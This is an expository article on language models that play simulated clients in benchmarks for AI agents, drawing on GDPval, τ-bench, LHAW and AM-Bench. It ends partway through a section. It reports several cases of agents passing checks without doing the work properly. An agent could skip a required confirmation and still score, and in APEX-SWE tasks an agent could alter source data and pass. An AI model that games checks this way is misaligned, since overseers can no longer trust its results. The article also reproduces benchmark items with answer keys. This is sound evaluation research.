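# Language models as simulated clients in professional tasks for AI agents

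## What is a simulated client, and what is it meant to restore?

A simulated client is a language model that plays the person for whom someone does a piece of professional work. Researchers build simulated clients to test and train AI agents, which are systems in which a language model does a job by reading files, calling software tools and writing messages, then hands over the result. The client model receives a private description of who it is and what it needs. The agent receives a much shorter opening request, called the brief, and has to learn the rest by asking questions or showing a draft. A hidden requirement is a fact, constraint or preference that the client knows but the brief omits, and that changes what counts as good work. Researchers usually call the client model a user simulator, a wider term that also covers simulated customers, patients, supervisors and colleagues.

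A private golf club in Hawaii lets incoming members stay on the property while they buy or build a house there, and the manager of the concierge desk wants a written procedure for booking those stays. In an office, he might ask a colleague in one sentence to write up how they do these reservations. She does not know who will read the document, whether they will read it on paper or on a screen, or which booking systems it should cover, so she asks. The manager answers two of the questions and forgets the third. A few days later she sends a draft. The steps are right, but the manager sees that new staff would need pictures to find the correct button, which he had not thought to mention, and that the cover lacks the club's logo. She fixes both in a second draft.

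The manager revealed most of what he wanted because somebody asked him or showed him pages he disliked. He could hardly have asked for the pictures in his first sentence, because he didn't notice he wanted them until they were missing.

A simulated client can restore the exchange between client and professional, but it cannot supply knowledge the client lacks. The data company Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, opens with a woman who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to close the sale in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly found that either date would keep a tax exclusion worth up to $250,000, but it did not mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027 if the sale was delayed. She did not know that a deadline existed, so no question to her would have revealed it, and the agent had to know the tax code to warn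 her.

### What a one-shot task leaves out

The golf-club commission is a real test item, though the office version above is invented. It comes from GDPval, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems) that OpenAI released in September 2025. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, of which OpenAI made 220 public. People with an average of 14 years' experience in the occupation wrote the tasks. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable, which is the finished work product, such as a report, spreadsheet, slide deck or design. The average task would take an expert an estimated seven hours.

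A 2026 conference presentation of *GDPval* reproduces the golf-club prompt in full. The prompt gives the agent a role at the club and explains what the membership is. It specifies a formatted PDF with professional branding that works both in print and on a screen, and points to one file with the steps and another with the screenshots. It also states who will use the document and what for. The prompt answers every question the colleague had to ask and covers both of the manager's corrections.

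The requests are this complete because of how the experts wrote them. They started from work products of the kind they had already made, wrote a request that would lead to them, and revised it over an average of five rounds of review. Real clients don't have this hindsight, because they write their briefs before seeing any of the work.

A one-shot task is given in full in a single prompt, with no questions or revisions. Patwardhan and colleagues list among their limitations that the tasks are "precisely-specified and one-shot, not interactive", and they place work that involves communication between individuals out of scope. OpenAI's announcement, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), gives two examples of what this excludes. A lawyer may revise a legal brief after client feedback, or may have to talk to the client before deciding that a brief is the right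 thing to write at all. The second example is more significant because the conversation determines what the deliverable is.

The format has some advantages. All agents get the same information, so differences in their work come from the agents. A grader can also judge the result against the request without reading a conversation first, which helps because grading is already slow: a single comparison of deliverables took an expert more than an hour on average. The expert graders rated 89% of the public tasks as well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as such instructions are in real work. *DAYJOB* (2026), another professional benchmark, also cites this figure. However, a benchmark made only of good briefs cannot show how an agent handles a bad one.

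Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of missing context by shortening the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, counted in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). They cut details such as where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem, and what format the deliverable should take. GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, then did the tasks, and human experts graded the results. It did worse than with the full prompts, which the researchers attribute to trouble working out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the public task set, so its win rates do not match those in the main results.

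GPT-5 had no client to question and could only search the files or guess, so the experiment measures how much the missing context hurts performance, but not how much of that loss a few questions would recover. It also combines two kinds of omission. An agent can find the right column in a spreadsheet if it looks hard enough, but a preference about format may exist only in the client's head. A client who answers questions would probably help mainly with preferences, but the experiment can't separate the two. The human professionals in GDPval's comparisons didn't need to ask anything either, because the people who wrote the tasks also produced the human deliverables. Other work, such as Pu, Lee and Denton's *LHAW*, removed information from long tasks and then gave agents a simulated user to question. Models varied widely in how well they recovered.

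The one-shot format also matters for training. A reward is a number that scores one attempt at a task. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model makes many attempts and becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did in the ones that scored well. OpenAI trained an experimental version of GPT-5 that improved at GDPval, though the announcement does not specify the method. Any reward from a one-shot task would tend to discourage asking questions, because a question gets no reply and the grader looks only at the deliverable. An agent that stops to ask gains nothing and may fail the task. In a prompt written to get better results from GPT-5, Patwardhan and colleagues similarly told it to make the submission "complete and self-contained", and to come as close as it could where the environment made full completion impossible. That is sensible advice for a test with no client, but a consultant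 who handled every vague brief this way would lose clients.

Agents have meanwhile become good at fully specified tasks. In GDPval's 2025 results, experts judged the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human deliverable 47.6% of the time. By the 2026 conference presentation, the top model had reached roughly 74%. A growing share of the remaining uncertainty about these systems therefore concerns the part of the job that GDPval leaves out.

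OpenAI said in 2025 that later versions of GDPval would include more interactive work and more tasks that require handling ambiguity. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have released such a version. Its economists still use the existing benchmark. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), published on December 2, relates gains on GDPval to growth in business use of its strongest models, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) describes the benchmark as consisting of "self-contained professional tasks". OpenAI's newer benchmark, *LifeVal*, covers everyday matters such as finding childcare and dealing with government paperwork, and is not an interactive version of GDPval.

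For *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of economic value per unit of energy, the company Snorkel AI extended GDPval's format with 83 more occupational tasks, each with a request, source files and a list of grading criteria. These tasks are larger than GDPval's, with a median of six reference files rather than one and a median of 4.0 expert hours rather than 2.34, but they don't include a person the agent can talk to.

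### The τ-bench loop

A method for putting the client back into the task already existed when GDPval came out. It came from customer service, where conversations are short and the stakes are a refund or a seat on a plane. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) developed it in *τ-bench* (tau stands for tool, agent and user) at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. Most agent benchmarks of the time gave the agent all the information up front. Dialogue researchers already had simulated users, but these followed hand-written rules or symbolic specifications, and the alternative was to pay crowd workers to play the part. A language model can improvise the user's side of the conversation in ordinary prose from a short description, and can repeat it in different words as often as the researcher likes.

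One run of a τ-bench task goes as follows.

1. A language model, GPT-4 in the original, receives a private instruction as its system prompt, the standing text that a model reads before any conversation starts. This model plays the customer. The agent never sees the instruction.
2. The agent receives a different system prompt, a policy document with the shop's or airline's rules. It also gets tools, which are functions that look things up in a database or change it.
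3. The customer opens with a request. On each turn the agent either sends the customer a message or calls a tool, up to a limit of 30 actions. The customer sees the messages but never the tool calls.
4. The customer sends a fixed stop signal, and the conversation ends.
5. A program compares the database as the agent left it with the one correct final state that the task's author recorded. It also searches the agent's messages for any facts that the customer needed to hear.

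The reward is r = r_action × r_output, where r_action is 1 if the two databases match and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required facts. Each factor is otherwise 0. An agent that issues the right refund but never tells the customer the amount she asked about therefore scores 0.

Yao and colleagues model the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of someone who must act without seeing the full state of the world. The state consists of the database and the user, and the agent learns about both only through its actions. The same tool call on the same data always has the same effect, but the user's replies can vary because each is randomly sampled from a language model. Agent benchmarks already had a database, and τ-bench added the user, whose role a simulated client takes over.

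One of the retail tasks shows how much detail a short instruction can contain. The customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions, and she is to mention both requests together. If the shop can do only one, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know the savings for each. She is also in debt, sad today, and very brief.

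The shop's policy allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so Mei cannot have both. The agent knows this, but she does not. The agent also doesn't know which she would choose, since that depends on a preference that she reveals only in conversation. This is a small example of a hidden requirement. The bottle cost 54.04, and the answer key gives 41.64 for the exchange. The return saves more, so the only correct change to the database is a return of the bottle with the refund to her credit card. The agent's messages must also contain both numbers, because she asked for both. The agent can look up anything in any order and word its messages however it likes.

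Without the line about saving the most money, the test would be unreliable. When the agent asked Mei to choose, the model playing her would have to make up an answer, perhaps the return in one run and the exchange in the next. The database would end in different states, and the agent would fail half the time even if it made no mistakes. Yao and colleagues give payment methods as their example: if the instruction leaves out which card the customer prefers, different runs end differently.

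They removed such gaps by trial and error. An author wrote a first instruction, ran the task with an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo, read the transcript, and fixed any wording that had let the simulated customer stray from the intended request. The author repeated this until the instruction seemed unambiguous, and used corrected copies of the agent's actions in the answer key. The team then ran each of the 115 retail tasks more than 40 times with the same model and rechecked every task with a success rate at or near zero. A low rate can mean that the task is hard or that it is flawed, and telling which requires reading the transcripts.

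This work is slow, and it left some errors in the instructions. When the authors later reviewed 40 failed runs of another model, GPT-4o, they traced four to typos or ambiguities in the instructions, which they then fixed. They also acknowledge a bias, because they had tuned the customers' instructions on the behaviour of one agent, GPT-4 Turbo. Those instructions may not cover questions that a different agent would ask. This is a greater concern with better agents, and a much greater one when the subject is a consulting report instead of a water bottle.

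In return, anyone can repeat the test. The conversation varies from run to run but the correct outcome stays fixed, so the same task can measure an agent's reliability as well as its ability. The original paper proposed a measure for this called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of a task. If c out of n runs succeeded, the estimate for that task is (c choose k) / (n choose k), and these estimates are then averaged over tasks. An agent that succeeds in six runs out of eight has a success rate of 75%, but its pass^2 is 15/28, or about 54%. GPT-4o, the best agent in the paper, completed 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks in a single run, and its pass^8 in retail was below 25%. Those scores come from models that are now several generations old. Repeating a task was cheap even at 2024 prices, since a retail conversation cost about 38 cents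 for the agent and 23 cents for the simulated customer.

A reward of 1 does not guarantee good service. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could issue the right refund without first getting the customer's confirmation, which the policy requires, and the database check would not catch it.

The simulated customer can also fail. The paper lists instructions that contain mistakes, customers who don't know the shop's rules, and a customer model that forgets, miscalculates or strays from its instruction. In one run, the model accepted the lamp the agent recommended without checking whether it had the features specified in the instruction. The paper's defence is that real customers are like this too, and that the agent's job includes coping with them. This seems right for ignorance of the rules, since hardly anyone reads a returns policy. It is a weaker defence when the model strays from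 its instruction, because the customer then no longer wants what the answer key assumes, and the agent is marked as failing for the model's error. Audits of simulator errors and comparisons with real customers are needed to find out whether models make the same kinds of mistakes as people.

Later benchmarks kept the private instruction and the conversation but changed the person and the job. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulates users who start with underspecified goals, so the main task is to find out what they prefer. TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm, has simulated colleagues. The last step, the comparison with one correct database, is harder to apply to other jobs.

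### When many answers are acceptable

Yao and colleagues chose shops and airlines partly because common sense is enough to write the data and the rules. They suggested medicine, tax and law as harder domains for later. The bigger change in those fields, beyond their more complicated rules, is in what the agent hands over at the end. A golf club's booking procedure, for example, has no single correct version, unlike the shop's database, which has one correct state after Mei Davis's conversation.

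*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) compares two public benchmark tasks that show the gap. In one, from OfficeQA Pro, the agent must compute a number from US Treasury bulletins, and a program checks it by exact match or within a numerical tolerance. In the other, from GDPval, a federal grants office needs a tool for assessing the risk of applicants. One competent compliance officer might build a weighted scoring sheet, and another a questionnaire with a short guide for reviewers. Both could serve the office well, but a program that compared either file with a stored answer would reject it.

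GDPval gets around this by having experts from the occupation read the request and rank two or more unlabelled deliverables. Experts who graded the same work agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader that Patwardhan and colleagues trained agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Some of that disagreement is probably unavoidable, because the graders weigh style, layout and relevance as well as correctness. A database comparison, by contrast, gives the same result each time it is run on the same database.

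The other common tool is a rubric, a list of criteria against which a grader, often another language model, checks the deliverable. *DAYJOB*, whose tasks end in documents such as appeal letters, credit memos and audit workpapers, describes this kind of grading as common for open-ended work. A rubric can leave the form of the deliverable open. For example, many different documents could meet the criterion "Every step that involves the booking software has a screenshot", and a grader can still judge each one with a yes or no.

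When a task includes a simulated client, the client's needs are recorded in both the rubric and the client sheet, the private text from which the client model answers. In τ-bench the corresponding pair was the customer's instruction and the answer key, and repeated trial runs could expose a mismatch between them because there was only one right outcome. A mismatch between a client sheet and a rubric is easier to overlook. If the rubric has a criterion that appears nowhere in the brief, the files or the client sheet, the agent loses marks for something it had no way to find out, and on a long task with dozens of criteria the loss looks like ordinary imperfection. If the sheet contains a need that the rubric omits, an agent that asks about it gets the same score as one that doesn't, and reinforcement learning on that score doesn't reward the model for asking.

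One part of τ-bench's design carries over unchanged. Yao and colleagues removed ambiguity from the customer's private instruction but allowed the customer's opening message to be vague. A professional brief can also be as short as the golf-club manager's one sentence, provided that his private instruction specifies what he will say when the agent asks who the readers are or sends a draft without pictures. His wish for screenshots has to be in the private instruction, so that the simulated manager can voice it, and in the rubric, so that the grader can check whether the agent acted on it.

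## Where do the hidden requirements come from?

Somebody has to write the golf-club manager's wish for screenshots on his client sheet. The easiest way is to take a complete brief, cut the line about screenshots, and give it to the simulated manager. An expert can also invent a manager and write down what he wants, or look up what a real one asked for in emails and in comments on old drafts. If the task already has a rubric, the expert can turn the criterion about screenshots back into a wish. Cutting lines from a complete brief has the most test results, mostly from office and software tasks.

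### Deleting parts of a complete brief

Deleting requirements from an existing brief takes little of an expert's time, because the full task and a way of grading the result are already written. Pu and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, automated the remaining work in LHAW (Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows). They took tasks from TheAgentCompany, from MCP-Atlas, which tests whether agents choose and use the right software tools, and from SWE-Bench Pro, which tests code repair.

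A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, first reads the complete prompt and picks out segments, each a single removable piece of information. It sorts them into four kinds:

- Goals: what to produce and what counts as finished, such as the file type or the columns a table must have.
- Constraints: thresholds, time ranges, rounding and methods, such as "top 5" or "last 12 months".
- Inputs: which file, database or version to use.
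- Context: background such as a company's overtime rule, or which people "the team" refers to.

The researchers derived these categories by examining which missing information made agents fail on 33 TheAgentCompany tasks. The categories therefore describe what agents need, which may differ from what clients forget to mention.

The model also gives each segment two scores, each 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task goes wrong if the agent uses a wrong value, and guessability is how easily the agent could recover the right one. A segment's priority is criticality × (1 − guessability). An output filename that has to be exact gets a priority of 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. An equally critical input file gets 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, because the agent might find it by listing the folder.

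Next, the model rewrites the prompt without the chosen segment. In one payroll task, the original prompt was to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a file of salary rates. The reduced prompt still names both files and specifies a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings", but no longer mentions a calculation. The model also writes down the question a good agent should ask, which here is what to calculate. A payroll clerk would probably guess the answer from the column headings, so having a model identify what is missing is not enough.

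Pu and colleagues therefore ran agents on each reduced prompt, with no user to ask, and used the results to sort the variants. In the categories below, c is the number of successful runs, and a terminal state is the pattern of checkpoints a run had passed and failed when it ended.

- Outcome-critical: c = 0, so the agent never succeeds without the missing item.
- Divergent: c > 0, and different runs end in different states.
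- Benign: c > 0, and every run ends in the same successful state.
- New task: c = 0, but every run ends in the same state, and a model acting as judge finds that the agent did everything the reduced prompt asked for.

The researchers discard the new tasks. For example, removing the age range from a request to find all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a request to find all users. An agent can correctly respond by listing everyone, so it has no reason to ask a question.

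Deleting segments from 13 TheAgentCompany tasks produced 233 candidates, of which 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. The outcome-critical count is probably too high. No reference model had finished four of the 13 tasks even with the full prompt, so variants of those tasks would fail whatever was deleted. LHAW also runs each variant only three times, and an agent with a 30% chance of success will fail all three runs about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

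The released set has 285 variants, each made by deleting one or two segments. The rates below are averages across models, and a variant counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Source of the tasks | Variants | Outcome-critical | Full prompt | Reduced prompt, no user | Reduced prompt, simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 100 | 50 | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 85 | 40 | 66% | 30% | 37% |
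| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 31 | 91% | 73% | 79% |

The simulated user, GPT-4.1 by default, receives the full prompt, the reduced prompt and a list of the information missing from the reduced prompt. The agent gets a tool for asking the simulated user questions. Unlike most agents used in offices, it is also warned that the task may lack critical information.

The sizes of the drops depend partly on the share of outcome-critical variants, which the researchers set much higher for MCP-Atlas than for SWE-Bench Pro. The recoveries depend on whether the agent asks. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and its pass rate rose from 69% to 91%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked and gained nothing.

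On MCP-Atlas, the outcome-critical label fits well. Claude Opus 4.5 passed all of the outcome-critical tasks with the full prompt, 14% with the reduced one, and 70% when it could ask a user. On SWE-Bench Pro, the label fits only one model. Without a user, GPT-5.2 passed none of the outcome-critical variants, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 45% of them, Gemini 3 Flash 39% and Gemini 3 Pro 26%. GPT-5.2 also passed every divergent and benign variant, which suggests that the variants were classified using its own runs. A requirement that is outcome-critical for one agent may therefore be one that another agent can guess. These models are about a year old, so the variants would need to be retested before use with a current model.

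The kind of information removed from a task also matters. When Pu and colleagues removed context from MCP-Atlas tasks, models still passed 75% to 92% of the variants, compared with 31% to 37% when they removed constraints. An agent might therefore have very little reason to talk to a client whose sheet contains mostly deleted background.

### Deleting a rule and still grading on it

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar scheme in *AM-BENCH* and ran into a problem relevant to anyone writing a client sheet. They adapted 48 command-line and office tasks, and gave each a complete version and six reduced ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the reduced versions and the researchers reviewed them. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the programs that feed a model its context and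 run its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

In AM-Bench, "constraint" covers permitted actions, access rules and material the agent must leave alone, whereas in LHAW it covers thresholds and methods. AM-Bench scores completion (doing the job) separately from compliance (keeping to the constraints), and success requires both.

Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with complete information, 19.4% with the context missing, and 12.5% with the goal missing. With the constraints missing, they succeeded in 0% of 2,880 runs, even though they completed the job slightly more often than with complete information (77.5% against 77.0%).

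In a meeting-scheduling task, for example, the agent has to find three slots for a customer review and draft the invitation. The complete version forbids opening protected profiles and validation packets, and the descriptions of the tools that open them say they are not needed. The version with missing constraints removes the prohibition, makes the descriptions neutral, and tells the agent to use any readiness or validation material that appears useful. The scoring program still fails an agent that opens a protected profile or a validation packet.

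This could be a fair test of caution if the tools looked dangerous, since a careful assistant doesn't open a file of passwords just because nobody told it not to. But here the reduced prompt encourages the action that the scoring penalizes, and asking wouldn't have helped because questions in AM-Bench get no reply.

The researchers instead estimated how much replies might have improved success. For each run in which the agent asked a question, they replaced the result with the average for the same model and harness on the complete version. They left the other runs unchanged. This estimate generously assumes that the client answers everything and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start. Success with a missing goal rises from 12.5% to 36.6%, but success with missing constraints reaches only 3.2%. Agents notice a missing goal but seldom notice a missing rule, so a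 simulated client who knows the rule but waits for a question would rarely get to state it.

### Writing the sheet by hand or from records

An expert who writes the sheet from scratch doesn't need a complete brief to start from, and can include things no brief would contain. τ-bench takes this approach, as do the clinicians who build simulated patients. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of errands that users delegate to an agent, annotators wrote one goal per task and a set of labelled facts that the user could reveal. Some of these facts are conditional, for example that the agent should cancel an order if a certain substitute is unavailable. Such a condition is hard to get by deleting parts of a prompt unless the original prompt happened to include it. The simulator answers only from the labelled facts, and human reviewers checked whether it did.

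*AgentHabit* (2026), which covers everyday tasks, adds the reason for each need. This takes one more sentence per item and seems well worthwhile. Suppose the golf-club manager's sheet lists only that he wants screenshots, and the agent asks whether photographs of the front desk would do. The simulated manager has to make up an answer. If the sheet also includes the reason, which is that new staff can't find the right button in the booking software, he can tell the agent that photographs of the front desk wouldn't help.

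Handwritten sheets fail when the author doesn't foresee a question, as with the payment card in τ-bench. A subtler risk is that the author, who already knows the ideal deliverable, tends to write a client who wants exactly that and whose requirements are tidy and compatible. Real clients make conflicting demands, such as a two-page report that covers everything.

Records could correct for this. A requirements document shows what a client eventually managed to put into words, and comments on a draft show what the client noticed only after seeing it. The expert would read and select records and remove names from them, instead of inventing requirements. Confidentiality is a serious obstacle. Office email is full of personally identifiable information, and GDPval (Patwardhan et al.) excludes tasks that need it. Comments also depend on the draft they were written about. "Move this table up" is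 useless to a simulated client whose agent has produced no table, so an expert has to work out the need behind it, perhaps that the finance director reads only the first page.

Researchers have so far used records more to model how clients communicate than to decide what they require. In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) analysed thousands of messages that developers had sent to coding agents and modelled their simulated developer on the most common type, but they took the requirements from existing benchmark tasks. τ^τ-bench, a benchmark of longer projects, however, removes facts from business records and gives them to a simulated client.

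### Turning rubric criteria into client needs

Copying a finished rubric onto the client's sheet would be a mistake, because many criteria describe competence rather than anything the client wants. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, separates explicit requirements from implicit ones, which a well-informed person would expect even if nobody asked for them. The warning that the condo seller in DAYJOB needed about her tax deadline is an implicit requirement. If her sheet included it, the agent could get the tax advice by asking her for it.

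The criteria worth moving to the simulated client are those that depend on the client's own facts and preferences, which cause trouble in a one-shot task. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) faults rubrics that assume and score on context the prompt doesn't give, such as a jurisdiction or an audience, but it makes an exception for anything the user said earlier in the conversation. A simulated client can therefore make such a criterion legitimate, as long as the client knows the missing context and will share it.

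Having a client to ask helps with preferences in the same way. *LifeSearch* (2026), whose tasks have about 20 criteria each, instructs its experts to prefer objective criteria and to limit unavoidable subjective preferences to optional aspects. That is sensible if the agent has no way to learn the preference. If the agent could ask the client, the golf club's taste in cover pages could carry full weight in the grading.

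The closest published example of using one list both to simulate the user and to grade the agent comes from question answering, not professional work. In *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026), a model blurs or removes details from exam questions in mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning, and lists what it removed in the same step. A second model uses the list to play the user and to judge whether the agent obtained every item before answering. In one example, a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain becomes "a patient" with chest pain. The list includes his age, his medical history and the sudden onset.

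The sheet and the rubric come from the same list, so they always match, but both can include a detail that the task doesn't require. For example, if the ECG alone settles the diagnosis, an agent that never asks about hypertension misses a listed item that doesn't affect the diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues checked the format of every item automatically and audited a sample for quality, but this is weaker evidence that a detail is necessary than seeing agents fail without it.

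The rubric can also be derived from the client. In *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation* (2026), a setup model invents collaborators with preferences, and agents do the work five times. After each run, a judge model drafts a rubric from the stated preferences, the objectives and the finished files. It then merges the five drafts. This saves expert time, but because the judge reads the files before writing the criteria, it may reward something the agents happened to produce that no collaborator wanted.

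### An audit sample, converted

GDPval covers accountants and auditors, and a task in the style of their work makes a convenient illustration. An audit manager has a spreadsheet of 1,516 rows and wants a member of staff to check some of them against the underlying records. The first step is to decide how many. A common method is Cochran's formula with a correction for a finite population:

n₀ = z²p(1 − p) / e²

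n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1) / N)

Here z reflects the confidence level (1.645 for 90%, 1.96 for 95%), p is the expected share of rows with an error, e is the tolerable error, and N is the number of rows. Setting p to 0.5 gives the largest and therefore safest sample size.

The manager wants 90% confidence and a 10% tolerable error, which gives n₀ = 67.65 and n = 64.8, or 65 rows after rounding up. An agent that doesn't know this and assumes 95% and 5% gets n₀ = 384.16 and n = 306.7, or 307 rows. Its arithmetic is correct and its sample is statistically stronger, but somebody has to check 242 more rows than the manager wanted, which takes about 40 hours at ten minutes a row.

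To convert the task, an expert moves the two values from the brief to the client sheet.

| Part of the task | Text after the conversion |
|---|---|
| Brief | Please work out how many rows of the attached population we need to test, pick them at random and show your workings. Use Cochran's formula with p = 0.5 and the finite-population correction. |
| Client sheet | You are the audit manager. You want 90% confidence and a 10% tolerable error, because this is a low-risk area and the team has little time for testing. You have not worked out the sample size. |
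| Rubric, first line | The workings use 90% confidence and a 10% tolerable error. |
| Rubric, second line | The sample size follows correctly from the values used, and is 65 rows for the manager's values. |

The first rubric line is for asking about both values, and the second is for calculating correctly. An agent that assumes 95% confidence and 5% tolerable error and correctly gets 307 rows loses only the first line. An agent that asks about just one value also loses only the first, ending up with 91 rows if it learns the tolerable error or 230 if it learns the confidence level. An agent that learns both values but gets the correction wrong loses only the second.

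The brief specifies the formula because auditors use several. With the manager's two values, a method that plans to find no errors in the sample needs only about 22 rows. The audit manual *Sampling Workflow* gives an example of another plan, which allows for one misstatement and needs 134 items for 95% assurance that misstatement is below 3.5%. If the brief didn't specify the formula, the rubric would have to accept any recognised method and could no longer use the number 65 to check whether the agent had asked.

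An agent may well notice the gap and carry on anyway. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) studied agents that write research reports from vague queries and found that when they noticed missing information, they usually stated an assumption instead of asking. In three of its four conditions, runs with stated assumptions lost more quality than runs in which the agent noticed nothing. The paper suggests that agents may mainly notice the larger gaps. In the audit task, writing "assuming 95% confidence" would at least let the manager catch the problem, but the deliverable would still contain 307 rows.

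### Checking a converted task

After the conversion, the expert must make sure that the agent can't get the item any other way. Confidence levels are round numbers, and agents will guess them. McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, reprinted from the American accountants' institute, appears beside a matching table for 10% risk, so an agent that knows the textbooks has at least two reasonable choices. Running the task several times without a client, as LHAW does, will show how often agents guess 90% and 10%. The expert can also make a second copy of the task in which the manager wants 95% and 5%. An agent that never asks can pass both only by guessing differently each time.

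The audit task would stay in under LHAW's rule about new tasks, even if all the trial runs assume 95% and 5%. Those runs would all fail and all arrive at 307, just like the agents that listed every user, but LHAW's instructions forbid the judge to count a task as complete if the agent relied on an assumption beyond the prompt.

The files also need to be searched for anything that reveals the hidden requirement. Last year's workpaper might give the confidence level, or a template might have exactly 65 blank lines. In their instructions for AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues call for reading the request together with the names, descriptions, outputs and error messages of every tool, because any of them can reveal what was removed from the request. Even so, in a sales task whose instructions no longer identified the authoritative source, one tool still had "primary data" in its name. Finding the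 answer in a file is good work in an office, but it means the item tests searching rather than asking.

Whether a real client would know the item depends on who the client is. For example, the auditing standard of the Australian board AUASB makes the auditor responsible for choosing a sample size that reduces sampling risk to an acceptably low level. An audit manager can therefore be expected to have a view on confidence and tolerable error, but the company under audit cannot. A simulated finance director who specified a 90% confidence level would be making the auditor's decision. The expert who wrote the task can usually tell within a minute whether the client would know the item, but a pipeline that deletes segments automatically doesn't check this.

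The last check is whether the agent could have learned everything the rubric rewards. During GDPval's reviews, a specialist in the occupation confirmed that someone else in that occupation could complete each task with the context provided. Moving two values to a client sheet invalidates that confirmation, so the specialist should repeat it with the brief and the sheet side by side. It can also help to give several agents the brief with the whole sheet pasted in and see which marks they still lose. Some of these losses will be ordinary mistakes, but a criterion that every agent fails may depend on something only the rubric's author knows, like the access rule in AM-Bench's scheduling task.

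It also helps to record where each requirement comes from and which line of the rubric checks it, as *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* recommends for benchmarks in general. The paper reviews the tests for 25 public tasks in the coding benchmark APEX-SWE and identifies 13 tasks in which an agent could alter data from the source and still pass. The same problem would arise here if a manager insisted on 90% but the rubric checked only whether the workings were on a separate tab.

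### Do real clients leave out what deletion removes?

Simulating a client by deleting requirements from a finished task description may produce omissions very different from those a busy person would make. In one of LHAW's examples, a spreadsheet task originally required all values to be horizontally centred in their cells. After deletion, the instruction reads "Make sure all cell values are in their cells". A real client is unlikely to write that, and an agent could learn to spot such damaged sentences without learning what clients tend to leave out.

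Raghavendra and colleagues raise a broader version of the objection. Citing a large study of real coding sessions, they point out that developers mostly open with a short, vague request and add requirements as they review the work. In earlier benchmarks with a simulated user, the opening request is fairly complete except for a particular gap, so the agent only has to notice that gap. In SWE-Interact, the simulated developer has the full specification for one of 75 coding tasks but opens with a brief overview that leaves out nearly all of it. The best models solved about half of these tasks when given the full specification at the start, but only about a quarter when they started from the overview.

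That drop doesn't isolate the effect of realistic vagueness, because the conversations are also much longer and the simulated developer makes mistakes. About 12% of the failure labels were for requirements that the developer never mentioned to the agent. Hiding more of the brief gives the simulator more to leave out, and its omissions are counted as the agent's failures.

The amount removed also matters in LHAW. On MCP-Atlas with one segment removed, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 60.5% of variants alone and 73.7% with a user. With two removed, it passed 38.7% alone and 80.6% with a user, so the gain from having a user was about three times as large.

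The evidence on vagueness is less consistent. When Pu and colleagues replaced segments of TheAgentCompany tasks with phrases like "the file", Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate was 19.2%, against 29.6% when the segments were deleted. They suggest that a vague phrase leads the agent to make a confident wrong assumption, while the agent may notice a gap. In AM-Bench, by contrast, missing information was worse than ambiguous information for goals, context and constraints. The two results may not conflict, because AM-Bench's missing versions can remove the whole deliverable, whereas LHAW removes details such as a colour code. Still, real clients surely use vague phrases more often than they leave gaps mid-sentence, and the released LHAW variants use only deletion.

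The way experts write briefs partly justifies deleting details from them to create hidden requirements. Reviewers probably asked for some of the detail in GDPval's prompts, and those details are quite plausibly what the client would have left out the first time. An expert could mark them in a few minutes, which would give a better basis for deletion than a model's estimate of how critical each detail is. Deletion still wouldn't supply needs that a client has never put into words, because they aren't in the prompt, or needs that contradict each other, because reviewers remove contradictions.

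None of these studies compares deleted items with what real clients left out of their first message for the same job. Pu and colleagues list validation against human-curated ambiguity as future work.

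## What decides when a simulated client reveals something?

A disclosure rule is an instruction in the client model's prompt about when it may reveal an item on the client sheet. The audit manager's sheet, for example, contains two numbers, 90% confidence and a 10% tolerable error, and the task writer has to decide what will make him reveal them. If he states both in his first reply, an agent that only asked whether to start learns as much as one that asked about the confidence level. If he answers every question with "use your judgement", the agent has wasted messages and still has to guess, as it would in a one-shot task.

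Researchers have tried such rules in customer service, personal errands, database work and questions to a general-purpose assistant. The simulated clients typically have only a few facts each, far fewer than someone commissioning a consulting report would have.

### The parts of the prompt

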